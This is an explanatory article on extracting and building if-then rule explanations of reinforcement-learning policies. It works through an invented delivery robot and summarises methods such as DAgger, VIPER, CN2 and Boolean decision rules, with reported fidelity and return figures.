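# Rule-based explanations of reinforcement-learning policies

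## What is a rule-based explanation of a trained agent?

A rule-based explanation of a trained agent is a set of if-then statements that describes how the agent acts in terms a person can follow, such as "if the battery is low, go to the charger." These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error. Most modern ones store what they have learned in a neural network, as a large set of numbers that people can't read as instructions. Some explanations give an action for every situation the agent can meet, while others give only the one or two rules that answer a particular question about it.

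### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent observes the *state*, which is the information it has about its situation, and takes an *action*. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*, that rates how the step went. The agent aims to maximize the *return*, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1.

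The agent learns a *policy*, a mapping from states to actions. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Many agents derive their policy from *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, a standard algorithm described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), updates its estimate of Q(s, a) after every step, moving it towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state. The agent can then choose the action with the highest Q-value. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses low Q-values to find the actions that an agent avoids in a given situation.

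Q-values explain an agent's choices poorly. Suppose a robot's Q-value is 7.2 for charging and 6.5 for driving on. The robot will charge, but the two numbers don't show whether the battery, the load or the corridor ahead made the difference. *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) makes this criticism of plain tables of Q-values as much as of neural networks.

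### An invented delivery robot

The robot below is a made-up example, small enough to check by hand. Its state consists of three true-or-false facts: the battery is low (B), there is an obstacle ahead (O), and the robot is carrying a parcel (C). This gives eight possible states. The robot has three actions. The last column shows how many of every 100 steps it spends in each state.

| What is true | Action | Visits per 100 steps |
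|---|---|---|
| nothing | forward | 40 |
| C | forward | 20 |
| O | turn | 15 |
| O and C | turn | 5 |
| B | charge | 8 |
| B and C | forward | 6 |
| B and O | charge | 4 |
| B, O and C | turn | 2 |

The table is the robot's entire policy. When the robot is carrying a parcel, it ignores a low battery, which a newcomer might not expect.

### Why a neural policy is hard to read

A table with eight rows is easy to read, but twenty true-or-false facts would need 1,048,576 rows, and nobody can list all the states of an agent that sees through a camera. A neural network replaces the table with a calculation. It takes the state as numbers, transforms them through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a score or probability for each action. The network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, contain the whole policy, but there may be no single weight that represents "the battery is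 low".

People can sometimes work out what the numbers in a network do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did so for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They inspected by hand all 96 channels of its internal memory, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the game board, and found the planned paths of the boxes and the player in 59 of them. Erasing what those 59 had stored from the previous step cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37, which is good evidence that these channels hold the plan. But they could not interpret 21 channels, and they describe the work as a partial reverse-engineering. More generally, methods for explaining the internal mechanisms of networks have lagged behind what the networks can do, according to *Understanding AI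 from the Inside* (2026).

AI systems may turn out to be better than people at reading a network's weights. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), an AI model examined the weights of small game-playing networks and reported the action each network takes after each of fifteen histories of an opponent's play. It got 528 of 540 actions right, and the twelve errors came from two replies that gave the correct sequence shifted by one place. So it is too strong to say that the weights of small networks cannot be read. But the model's output was a table of fifteen entries per network. For an agent with a million states, even a perfectly accurate table would be no more use to a person than the weights, so the case for rules rests on their being short.

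### Predicates, rules and the order of rules

B, O and C are *predicates*, statements about a state that are either true or false. A *rule* has the form "if these conditions hold, take this action"; the conditions are its *body* and the action is its *head*. Logicians write the head first, so that "if the battery is low and there is no parcel, charge" becomes

charge ← B, not C

with the comma standing for "and". The same notation can speak of objects. In a toy world of stacked blocks, *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the rule move(X, Y) ← top(X), on(X, Z), isFloor(Y), which tells the agent to take the top block of a pile and put it on the floor.

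A person usually chooses the predicates in advance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from an agent's recorded behaviour, but a user first defines the predicates for the actions and the main features of the environment. The choice of predicates limits what any explanation can express. For example, if the delivery robot actually turned whenever the floor changed colour, no combination of B, O and C would reveal it.

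There are two ways to put several rules together. In an *unordered rule set*, every rule has to hold on its own, whatever the others say. Five such rules reproduce the robot's policy:

- charge if B and not C
- turn if O and not B
- turn if O and C
- forward if not O and not B
- forward if not O and C

Rules with the same head merge into one statement. For example, the robot turns if (O and not B) or (O and C). This OR of ANDs is called *disjunctive normal form*. The robot turns if all the conditions in at least one bracket hold.

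In an *ordered rule list*, the reader starts at the top and the first rule whose conditions hold decides the action. The robot's policy then shrinks to three lines:

1. If B and not C, charge.
2. Else if O, turn.
3. Else forward.

This list is exact because it gives the right action in all eight states. For example, when the battery is low and there is an obstacle but no parcel, line 1 applies and the robot charges. If there is also a parcel, line 1 does not apply, so line 2 makes the robot turn.

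The list uses three conditions where the set used ten, but its lines can be false when quoted alone. "If O, turn" is true below line 1 but false by itself, because the robot meets an obstacle in 26 of 100 steps and charges in 4 of those. The third line would be even less accurate, since without the first two it would mean that the robot always goes forward. Unordered rules are safer to quote individually, but two of them can apply at once and prescribe different actions. *Decision Rules*, a textbook chapter on such models, gives two remedies: making the rules mutually exclusive, or settling conflicts by something like a weighted vote. The robot's five rules need neither, because any two that overlap prescribe the same action.

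### Rules extracted afterwards and rules built in

The robot's rules could have come about in two ways. Somebody might have trained a neural network and then fitted rules to its behaviour. Those rules are a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the agent while the network still makes the decisions. Alternatively, training might have produced the rules directly, in which case the rules are the policy and there is no underlying network.

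Research has leaned towards the second approach. Of the papers up to 2024 that Saulières surveyed, 54 train a readable policy and 34 build a readable surrogate for an opaque one. For policies written as rules, the imbalance is larger, at twelve papers to two. These last figures understate the interest in extracting rules, though, because half of the 34 surrogates are decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions where each path from top to bottom amounts to a rule.

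McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) give a clear example of extraction in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*. Their agent was a neural network that estimated Q-values from an image of a five-by-five grid, and its task was to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. They trained it three times, ran it in 500 new grids after each training run, and recorded its traces, the sequences of states it met and actions it took. They described each state by the contents of a small block of squares in front of the agent, and trained a rule learner to predict the action from that description. The output was an OR of ANDs. In one sample rule, the agent turns if there is lava ahead, or if there is a wall ahead and the square to the left is empty.

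The extracted rules differed in how accurately they described the agent. The rule to turn when lava is ahead matched the agent's choice 99 per cent of the time, but the rule to turn when a wall is ahead matched it only 58 per cent of the time, because the agent sometimes drove into the wall instead. Both rules look sensible, so a reader who didn't see these percentages would trust them equally.

Yang and colleagues instead trained rules from the start. Each action has its own set of weighted conditions. The action's Q-value in a given state is the sum of the weights of the conditions that hold, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. In blackjack, for example, holding 20 or more adds 0.349 to the Q-value of taking no further card. Unlike the robot's rules, these give numbers instead of actions, so a reader has to add them up to see what the agent will do, but the reader can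 see everything that goes into the decision.

With the number of rules fixed at ten, this agent scored −147.65 on a task where it had to drive a weak car out of a valley, almost the same as the −147.51 scored by a neural network that learns Q-values. On a task where it had to pick up and deliver taxi passengers, it scored −21.49, while the network scored 3.27 and a plain Q-table scored 10.60. Yang and colleagues attribute the low taxi score to the fixed number of rules, which was too small for a complicated strategy.

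That loss is the main argument for extraction. McCarthy and colleagues point out that policies which have to be readable can perform worse, and that in a safety setting one may not want to give up any performance for an explanation. Yang and colleagues correctly object that explanations produced after training are separate from the process that makes the decisions, and so cannot show the agent's internal logic. An extracted rule such as "Lava ahead: turn" describes a regularity in what the agent does, but the network may produce that behavior in a way that has nothing to do with the rule. For many purposes the regularity is enough, provided somebody has checked how often it holds. A built-in rule needs no such check, because it is part of the policy and so cannot misdescribe it.

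### Two senses of "complete"

A "complete" set of rules can mean one that gives an action in every state, or one that gives the agent's own action in every state. The second is much harder to achieve. The rule "always go forward" gives the delivery robot an action in all eight states, but it matches the robot's actual policy in only three of them, which account for 66 of 100 steps. The rule "if B and not C, charge" is correct in the two states where it applies but gives no action in the other six.

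Here, a rule set is *complete* if it gives an action in every state, and *exact* if it also gives the same action as the agent in every state. The robot's three-line list is both complete and exact.

A rule list is complete if some rule fires in every state. This is easy to guarantee: Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, ends every ordered list with a default rule whose empty body always holds. A complete list can still disagree with the original network, and he computes the rate of disagreement separately. He then edits the lists, keeping any change that raises the return. When he had cut the network's training short, the edited program collected more reward than the network in all fifteen repetitions of the experiment. Such an edit can improve the policy while making it a less accurate description of the original network.

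A rule set without a default can easily leave situations where no rule applies. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) says this happens with extracted rules because the procedure discards rare conditions and because the agent later meets conditions absent from the recorded data. Its method adds an approximation step that supplies an action in these cases.

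Built-in rules can also have gaps, even when the agent scores fairly well. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to stack blocks using logical rules. The rules move a free block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. They don't cover the case where every block is on the floor, which is how the training task begins, so the agent has to move at random until a column exists. Its average return was still 0.910, where the best possible was 0.940.

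### The whole list and the short answer

People who work alongside the delivery robot will rarely ask for its whole policy. If they ask when it charges, the answer is the first line of the list (when the battery is low and it has no parcel). If they see it drive past the charger with its battery warning lit and ask why it didn't stop, the answer is "because it was carrying a parcel". This answer gives the one condition of line 1 that failed, not a whole line of the list. If they ask when the robot turns, line 2 alone would mislead them, because the exception from line 1 also applies. The robot turns when there is an obstacle, unless the battery is low and it has no parcel.

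Producing such answers is therefore a further task beyond finding the rules. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes an early system in which a robot answers general and targeted questions from the people it works with. The method applies to hand-written control code as well as learned policies, because a co-worker who can inspect the code may still be unable to pick out the behaviour that concerns them. The rules that answer one question form a *query-dependent subset*. Some systems select this subset from a complete rule set, and others generate it when the question is asked.

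Explanations of any length can be measured by their fidelity, coverage and readability. *Fidelity* is how often the rules give the same action as the agent. *Coverage* is the share of states, or of visited steps, in which at least one rule applies. *Readability* is how easily a person can understand and use the rules. Researchers often approximate readability by counting the rules and their conditions, and Veronese and colleagues list size alongside fidelity among the usual quantitative measures. *Decision Rules* also calls for conditions that use features a person can understand, which size does not measure.

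The measures trade off against each other even in the robot's small world. "Always go forward" is as short as a policy can be and covers every step, but it is wrong in 34 of 100 steps. "If B and not C, charge" is never wrong, but it applies in only 12 of 100.

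## How are if-then rules learned from a trained agent's decisions?

To extract rules from a trained agent, researchers record the action it takes in each of many states, then train a learning program to predict the action from the state. Spam filters are trained in a similar way, on emails that people have already sorted.

### The common procedure

Learning the rules starts with running the agent and recording each state it meets and the action it takes there. Over 1,000 steps, the delivery robot would give about 400 examples of going forward with nothing in the way, but only about 20 of turning with a low battery, an obstacle and a parcel. If the agent sees images or raw measurements, someone has to translate each state into predicates. A rule learner then searches for conditions that predict the action.

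The first rules often contain unnecessary conditions. For the robot, a learner might return both "charge if B, O and not C" and "charge if B, not O and not C". The obstacle makes no difference, so "charge if B and not C" can replace both. Some learners, such as RIPPER, prune each rule this way as soon as they have built it.

The finished rules need two tests. The first compares their actions with the agent's on traces not used for learning. The second lets the rules choose the actions in the environment and measures their return. Rules that match the agent on most decisions can still earn a much lower return, because a few mistakes in critical states can make an episode fail.

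### Why the agent's own visits are not enough

Suppose a first attempt on the delivery robot gives the rules "if O, turn; otherwise forward". These match the robot's action in 88 of 100 recorded steps and miss only the 12 in which it charges. But if the rules control the robot, it never charges, so once its battery is low it stays low. If obstacles and parcels then appear in the same proportions as in the battery-low rows of the robot's table, the rules choose the wrong action in 12 of every 20 steps. Their accuracy drops from 88 to 40 per cent only because the mix of states has changed. In a larger task, a surrogate can also reach states that the trained agent never enters, for which the record has no examples.

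Garrido-Merchán measured this effect on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land softly. He trained ordered rule lists on the states that a neural network had visited, dividing each of the eight measurements into two to twelve bins. Finer bins raised the lists' agreement with the network on new recordings. But when the lists controlled the lander, it crashed almost every time, with returns between −467 and −240, while the network averaged 221.

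The standard repair is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in a loop:

1. Record the agent and train a first surrogate on the record.
2. Let the surrogate act, and note the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, train a new surrogate, and go back to step 2.

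The training examples therefore shift towards the states the surrogate reaches when it is in control, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. For the delivery robot, 100 steps under the faulty rules, all with a low battery, would add 100 examples, 60 of them charging. A learner that ignored charging would then get 72 of 200 examples wrong, up from 12 of 100.

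On LunarLander, DAgger raised the return of Garrido-Merchán's lists to −201 with two bins per measurement and to 155 with twelve. Even the higher return is below the network's, and the longest lists had about 300 rules. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a DAgger list of about 34 rules scored 473, compared with the network's 490. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, DAgger made almost no difference. He attributes this to the task being self-correcting, so small errors don't carry the surrogate far from familiar states.

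DAgger needs an agent that can give its action for any state, and an environment where a bad surrogate can fail safely. The 2010 experiments used a human driver as the teacher for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. A trained network is a more convenient teacher than a human driver because it can label millions of states. A faulty surrogate controlling a real robot could do damage, so in practice the loop usually needs a simulator. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) describes a common variant in which the agent and the surrogate share control, with the agent's share shrinking each round.

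If the environment is small enough, one can ask the agent what it would do in every state, as Garrido-Merchán did in a key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, instead look for states where the agent is about to switch from one action to another. They estimate how strongly each feature pushes the agent towards each action, group the states by these estimates, and find a point on the border between each pair of groups for the agent to label. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, nine actions gave 36 border points. The resulting trees contain tests such as whether feature 12 is at most 14173.283. The features come from a neural network's compression of the screen, so a person can follow such a tree to an action without learning what the agent reacted to.

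### Trees turned into rules

Decision trees are popular surrogates partly because fast algorithms exist for training them. CART, a standard one, picks the test that best separates the actions, splits the examples by the result, and repeats this on each part.

The best first test for the delivery robot is O. The robot turns in 22 of the 26 steps with an obstacle ahead and goes forward in 66 of the 74 without one. The algorithm then tests B on both sides, followed by C where the battery is low. The finished tree has five tests and six endings, or *leaves*, which give six rules with a total of 16 conditions. Dropping the conditions that make no difference and merging the two charging rules leaves the unordered set of five rules and ten conditions from the previous section.

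Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, argued that plain DAgger wastes a tree's limited size by treating all mistakes alike. In some states almost any action will do, while in others a single error forfeits all later reward. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the agent expects from s under its own policy and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action there. The weight is how much the worst possible mistake would cost.

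Suppose the robot has a low battery and a clear path, with Q-values of 7.2 for charging, 6.5 for going forward and 6.4 for turning. The weight is 7.2 − 6.4 = 0.8. If there is also an obstacle, suppose the values are 7.0 for charging, 6.2 for turning and −3.0 for going forward. The weight is then 7.0 − (−3.0) = 10. The robot is in the first state for 8 of 100 steps and in the second for 4. Multiplying visits by weight gives 6.4 for the first state and 40 for the second, so a tree that can't get both right will get the first one wrong. The weight is a cautious estimate because it is based on the worst action, even if the tree's actual mistake would be a harmless turn.

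VIPER otherwise follows DAgger. The agent chooses the actions in the first round, and the latest tree chooses them after that. After each round, VIPER pools the examples from all rounds so far, draws a new sample in proportion to their weights, and trains a tree on it with CART. At the end, it keeps the best tree from any round. For agents that learn action probabilities but not Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the Q-value.

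An example from the same paper shows how misleading a plain count of mistakes can be. An agent walks left along a corridor and, one square before the end, steps down to collect a prize. A slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. The policy "always go left" matches the agent at every step but one, yet it misses the prize and earns nothing. The policy "always go right" earns nearly as much as the agent, despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

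Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER on the video game Pong for 80 rounds, with ten traces per round and the screen reduced to seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the original network did. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score of 21. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

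VIPER's trees were meant to be checked by a program and are small enough for that, but many are too large for a person to read. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, each of which gives one rule. The tree for a simulated running animal had 9,757 nodes. On cart-pole, by contrast, a tree with a single test and two actions was enough for a perfect score.

Later work has improved on these trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between tree size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to groups of agents. Saulières reports that MoËT, a successor that combines several expert models, beat VIPER on reward and agreement with the original agent.

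The weighting has a more basic drawback for explanation, because it makes the tree accurate where errors would greatly reduce the return, while a person may well ask about a state where the agent's choice hardly affects it. Liu and colleagues found that on one task in the strategy game StarCraft II, VIPER's explanations matched the agent's actions only about 40 per cent of the time. Their own method adds a measure of agreement to the reward signal that guides the extraction, and it did better than earlier methods on both agreement and reward in three StarCraft tasks. Protecting the return is the right objective for a surrogate that will replace the agent, but one meant to explain the agent also has to match its choices in states where they have little effect on the return.

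### Sharing the equal parts of a tree

Decision trees often repeat the same tests, because two branches that separate early can't share a test later. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, remove this repetition by taking the tests, or predicates, from a finished tree, arranging them in a fixed order in a decision diagram, and merging its identical parts.

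The order matters. The robot's tree with O at the top has five tests, and none of them can merge, because one side ends in turning where the other ends in going forward. If B comes first, C second and O last, the question about the obstacle appears in two places with the same outcomes below it. Merging these leaves three tests:

- **B:** if the battery is low, go to test C; if not, go to test O.
- **C:** if there is no parcel, charge; if there is one, go to test O.
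- **O:** if there is an obstacle, turn; if not, go forward.

The diagram is still exact and has the same logic as the three-line list in the previous section. Finding the best order of predicates is hard for large diagrams, so the program swaps neighbouring predicates and keeps the orders that make the diagram smaller. Rearranging can create impossible paths, such as one on which the temperature is both at most 19 and above 20. A further step finds and deletes these paths.

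The last reduction uses the states that the original policy covers, known as the *care set*. Outside this set the diagram may give any action, so the program chooses whichever action makes the diagram smallest. This can be risky if the care set comes from recorded traces. If the robot's record contained no step with both a low battery and a parcel, the program could delete test C, and the diagram would show that the robot always charges when its battery is low. Chakraborty and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they start from complete tables of a controller's decisions, computed by other software, rather than samples of a neural network's behaviour.

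In their tests, the new diagrams were only modestly smaller than plain trees. On average, the new diagrams were 77 per cent smaller than ordinary binary decision diagrams, which store every number bit by bit, and the trees were 73 per cent smaller. In about half the cases, the new diagrams were no larger than the trees.

### Sequential covering

Other learners build rules directly, one at a time. They find a good rule, remove the examples it covers, and search again using the remaining examples. CN2, an algorithm from 1989, works this way. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to trained agents.

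A good rule should cover many examples and be right about most of them. The version of CN2 that Coppens and colleagues use scores a rule by its *weighted relative accuracy*:

score = coverage × (precision − base rate)

Here precision is the share of covered steps in which the agent takes the rule's action, and the base rate is the share of all steps in which it takes that action. A rule that correctly predicts "forward" 66 per cent of the time gets no credit if the robot goes forward in 66 per cent of all steps.

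The search starts with single conditions, keeps the best few, and extends each by one more condition. The rule's action is whichever action is most common among the steps it covers. On 100 steps of the delivery robot, some of the candidates for the first rule are:

| Conditions | Steps covered | Action | Steps with that action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not O | 74 | forward | 66 | 0.172 |
| O | 26 | turn | 22 | 0.163 |
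| B | 20 | charge | 12 | 0.096 |
| not B | 80 | forward | 60 | 0.072 |
| not O, not B | 60 | forward | 60 | 0.204 |
| not O, not B, not C | 40 | forward | 40 | 0.136 |

The best single condition is "not O". Adding "not B" makes the rule perfectly precise and gives it a score of 0.60 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.204. A third condition would only reduce coverage, so the first rule is "if there is no obstacle and the battery is not low, go forward".

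The learner now deletes those 60 steps and searches the other 40. Among these, the best rule is "if the battery is not low, turn". This odd-looking rule is correct at this point in the list because every remaining step with a good battery has an obstacle ahead. The next rules are "if there is no parcel, charge" and "if there is an obstacle, turn", and a default of going forward covers the remaining steps. The list is exact, but it has five lines when three would be enough. The learner chose the best rule each time and never checked whether a different start would have given a shorter list.

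Garrido-Merchán builds his ordered lists by a similar greedy search, modelled on FOIL, a covering algorithm that can also learn rules with variables.

### Letting a rule choose among good actions

Ordinary CN2 requires one correct label for each example, but an agent may have two equally good actions. If the record contains only the one it took, the learner has to find conditions for an arbitrary choice. Coppens and colleagues instead label each state with the set of actions whose probability is at least 90 per cent of the highest action probability. If an agent jumps with probability 0.50 and moves right with probability 0.46, the threshold is 0.45 and both actions go into the set. A rule counts as correct if its action is in the set, so it can cover more examples.

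Coppens and colleagues illustrate this with an agent crossing a 20-by-20 grid to the top right corner, with a patch of mud near the middle. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good. If one of the two is chosen at random for each square, standard CN2 splits the grid into a patchwork of regions. The set-valued version finds two rules, which amount to walking to the right-hand edge and then going up. But these rules lead through the mud, so they added a second phase that looks for exceptions.

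In this phase the agent plays again while the program checks which action the rules would have chosen. When a rule would have chosen a different action from the agent's, the program stores the state and the agent's action as a new example for that rule. It balances these new examples with ones the rule got right and runs the learner again, starting from the old rule. In the muddy grid, replacing the first of the two rules with six more specific ones restored the best possible behaviour. The simple rules remain as headings above their exceptions, so a reader can see the overall plan first.

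The larger experiment used a level of a Mario game with red coins to collect and green and blue ones to avoid. The agent saw a 10-by-10 grid of squares around Mario, each containing one of 24 possible things, and chose among six actions. Coppens and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and gave the rule learner only the squares above and in front of Mario. They allowed at most five conditions per rule and required each rule to cover at least 20 examples.

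The first phase gave ten rules. Two move Mario right when there is a brick in one square and a red coin in another, which matches the aim of the game. But seven of the ten, including the default, make Mario jump. Jumping was the most common good action, but Mario has to move right to finish the level, so the rules could not obtain high returns. After refinement, they could, and their spread of scores over 50 episodes largely overlapped with the original agent's.

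The improvement made the rules longer. One refined rule has seven conditions, four of them about what is *not* in a square, and it takes some effort to see why together they mean "go right". The refined rules play well but are harder to read than the ten earlier rules, which play poorly. The refinement also collects its examples while the original agent is in control. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't query the agent in the states that the rules themselves would reach, and it counts every disagreement, regardless of the consequences. It worked on this level, but the LunarLander results suggest that it could fail on a task where mistakes do more harm.

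### Rules found by optimisation

Sequential covering never reconsiders a rule once it has chosen it. Boolean decision rule learning instead scores the whole group of rules for an action at once, and looks for the group with the lowest total cost:

cost = number of errors + penalty × (number of rules + number of conditions)

For the delivery robot's turns, the errors out of 100 steps and the sizes are as follows:

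| Turn if | Errors | Rules + conditions | Cost at penalty 0.5 | Cost at penalty 1 | Cost at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (O and not B) or (O and C) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| O and not B | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 11 |
| O | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Whoever sets the penalty decides which exceptions the reader will see. A small penalty selects the exact description. A penalty of 1 drops the rare case of turning with a low battery and a parcel, and a penalty of 3 leaves only "turn if there is an obstacle". Above 9, having no rule scores best, despite its 22 errors.

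Rules are hard to learn because there are so many possible rule bodies. Each predicate can appear as true, appear as false, or be absent, so twenty predicates allow about 3.5 billion bodies. In 2018, Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei published a way to avoid listing them all, using column generation. The program starts with a handful of bodies and finds the combination with the lowest loss, at first allowing fractions of a rule. It uses that solution to calculate which missing body would reduce the loss most, adds that body, and solves again. It repeats this until no addition helps or time runs out, then chooses whole rules from the bodies it has collected.

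McCarthy and colleagues applied this learner to their lava gridworld. Their agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes, with an average reward of 1.83 out of a possible 1.9. The learner handles only yes-or-no decisions, but the agent had three actions, so they learned two sets of rules in stages. The first set predicts whether the agent goes forward or turns, and the second predicts whether a turn is left or right.

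The first stage predicted 80 per cent of the agent's choices correctly and the second 84 per cent. The first stage scored only 62 per cent on F1, which combines the share of predicted turns that were real with the share of real turns that the rules found. This is lower than its accuracy because F1 doesn't count the steps that the rules correctly leave as "forward".

The rules for turning right varied in quality as much as the rules for turning at all. The agent always turned right when the goal was on its right, and did so in 88 per cent of cases when there was a wall on its left. But a rule with three conditions (lava ahead, an empty square to the left and an empty square diagonally ahead to the right) matched the agent's decisions only 69 per cent of the time.

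The hand-made features probably explain part of this. The agent saw the whole grid, but the rules could use only six squares in front of it, each marked as lava, a wall, the goal or nothing. If the goal was further away, the agent could still use its position to choose between left and right, but the rules could not. Changing the penalty would not fix that. McCarthy and colleagues also judged the rules only by how well they predicted the agent's actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent following the rules would reach the goal.

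### The methods on the same agents

Few studies compare these families on the same agents. The most direct comparison is by Garrido-Merchán, who used DAgger to extract four kinds of surrogate from the same 15 trained networks on each of two tasks, CartPole and Acrobot. The surrogates were his own ordered lists, CART trees, VIPER trees, and unordered rule sets that decide by vote, in the style of Coppens and colleagues. The figures below are the ordered list's return minus the other method's, averaged over six levels of detail.

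| Compared with | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| CART tree | −78.5 | −15.0 |
| VIPER tree | −76.2 | −14.0 |
| Voting rule set | +59.0 | +62.6 |

Trees did best on both tasks, though the differences on Acrobot were close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. Garrido-Merchán argues that a tree can use one test for many leaves, while a list has to repeat it in every rule that needs it. To check whether the lists did worse only because they split the measurements at poor thresholds, he gave them the thresholds that a tree would choose. This made the lists worse on CartPole and better on Acrobot, and on average they still did worse than the trees.

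VIPER did no better than plain CART here, although its weighting had reduced the size of trees about tenfold on Pong. This is possibly because CartPole and Acrobot are simple enough for an unweighted tree to get the critical states right anyway. The poor result for the voting rule sets is weaker evidence against the original method of Coppens and colleagues, because they use an ordered list and refine it afterwards.

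*ORCAID* (2026) compares a different group of surrogates, for agents whose actions are continuous quantities such as a force. Its own method, whose rules can combine several measurements in one condition, produced smaller models than ordinary decision trees and two established rule learners, RuleFit and Cubist, and those models performed strongly. Cubist came closest in performance. Neither comparison includes Boolean decision rules, so neither provides evidence on whether optimising all the rules together gives better surrogates than growing a tree or covering the examples one rule at a time.

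## How do rules handle continuous measurements and actions?

The robot's three predicates are either true or false, but most sensors return numbers. A real delivery robot would measure its battery charge as a percentage, and a person or program would have to decide what counts as low. Many agents also choose numbers as actions, such as a steering angle or a motor force, so their rules cannot simply name one of three actions.

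### Where to put a threshold

Rules usually turn a number into a condition by comparing it with a threshold. An expert can choose the threshold so that "high" means what people in the field expect, but the agent may not change its behaviour at that point. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* gives the example of an agent that tilts antennas in a phone network. An expert might call the signal quality high above 13 decibels, even though the agent takes several different actions around that value and its choices separate more cleanly at 10. Moving the threshold to 10 could make the rules more accurate, but an engineer would then probably misread "high".

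A program can instead split a measurement at its median, so that half of the recorded steps fall on each side. This ignores the agent's actions. Suppose the delivery robot starts charging when its battery falls below 20 per cent, and the battery is below that level in 20 of 100 recorded steps. The 50 steps below the median then include those 20 and 30 more. If the extra 30 come evenly from the good-battery rows of the robot's table, then below the median, with no obstacle and no parcel, the robot charges in 8 steps and goes forward in 15. With an obstacle and no parcel, it charges in 4 and turns in about 6. Rules that pick the most common action in each situation would never make the robot charge.

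A third option is to train a small decision tree on each measurement separately and use the thresholds it finds. The tree splits the steps into groups with low *Gini impurity*, which is the chance that two steps drawn at random from the same group have different actions. For the robot's battery, the impurity is 0.50 with no threshold, 0.48 with a threshold at the median and 0.41 with one at 20 per cent, so the tree splits at 20 per cent. A tree with more leaves gives more thresholds, and so more levels, such as low, medium and high. Because each tree uses only one measurement, it can miss a threshold that matters only in combination with another measurement.

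The same study compared tree-based and median thresholds on four tasks, with two levels per measurement. It recorded about 10,000 steps of a trained agent on each task, clustered them to find common combinations of levels, and turned these combinations into rules. The figures below are averages over several settings of the method. Fidelity is a percentage of recorded steps, and length is the number of combinations in the explanation.

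| Task | Fidelity, tree | Fidelity, median | Length, tree | Length, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 74.0 | 72.4 | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| LunarLander | 49.0 | 33.8 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Mountain Car | 81.8 | 68.3 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Antenna tilt | 78.2 | 67.1 | 16.0 | 19.7 |

The tree-based thresholds gave higher fidelity on every task, usually without making the explanation longer. However, the study measured fidelity on the same recordings that produced the rules, so these figures may be somewhat too high. Higher fidelity didn't guarantee better control either, since on CartPole the rules with median thresholds kept the pole up over a third longer than those with tree-based thresholds.

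### How many levels

With tree-based thresholds, the study then varied the number of levels from two to seven. These are the averages over the four tasks:

| Levels | Fidelity (%) | Length | Steps matching no rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7 | 14.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 17.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 80.2 | 20.3 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 79.8 | 21.3 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 79.4 | 20.6 | 6.7 |

Going from two levels to five added 5.5 points of fidelity and made the explanations about a third longer. It also reduced contradictions, as the average number of combinations listed under more than one action fell from 2.9 to 0.8. Fidelity stopped improving beyond five levels, probably because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the data. LunarLander has six continuous measurements and two yes-or-no leg contacts, which gives 256 combinations at two levels and 470,596 at seven,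 far more than 10,000 steps can cover.

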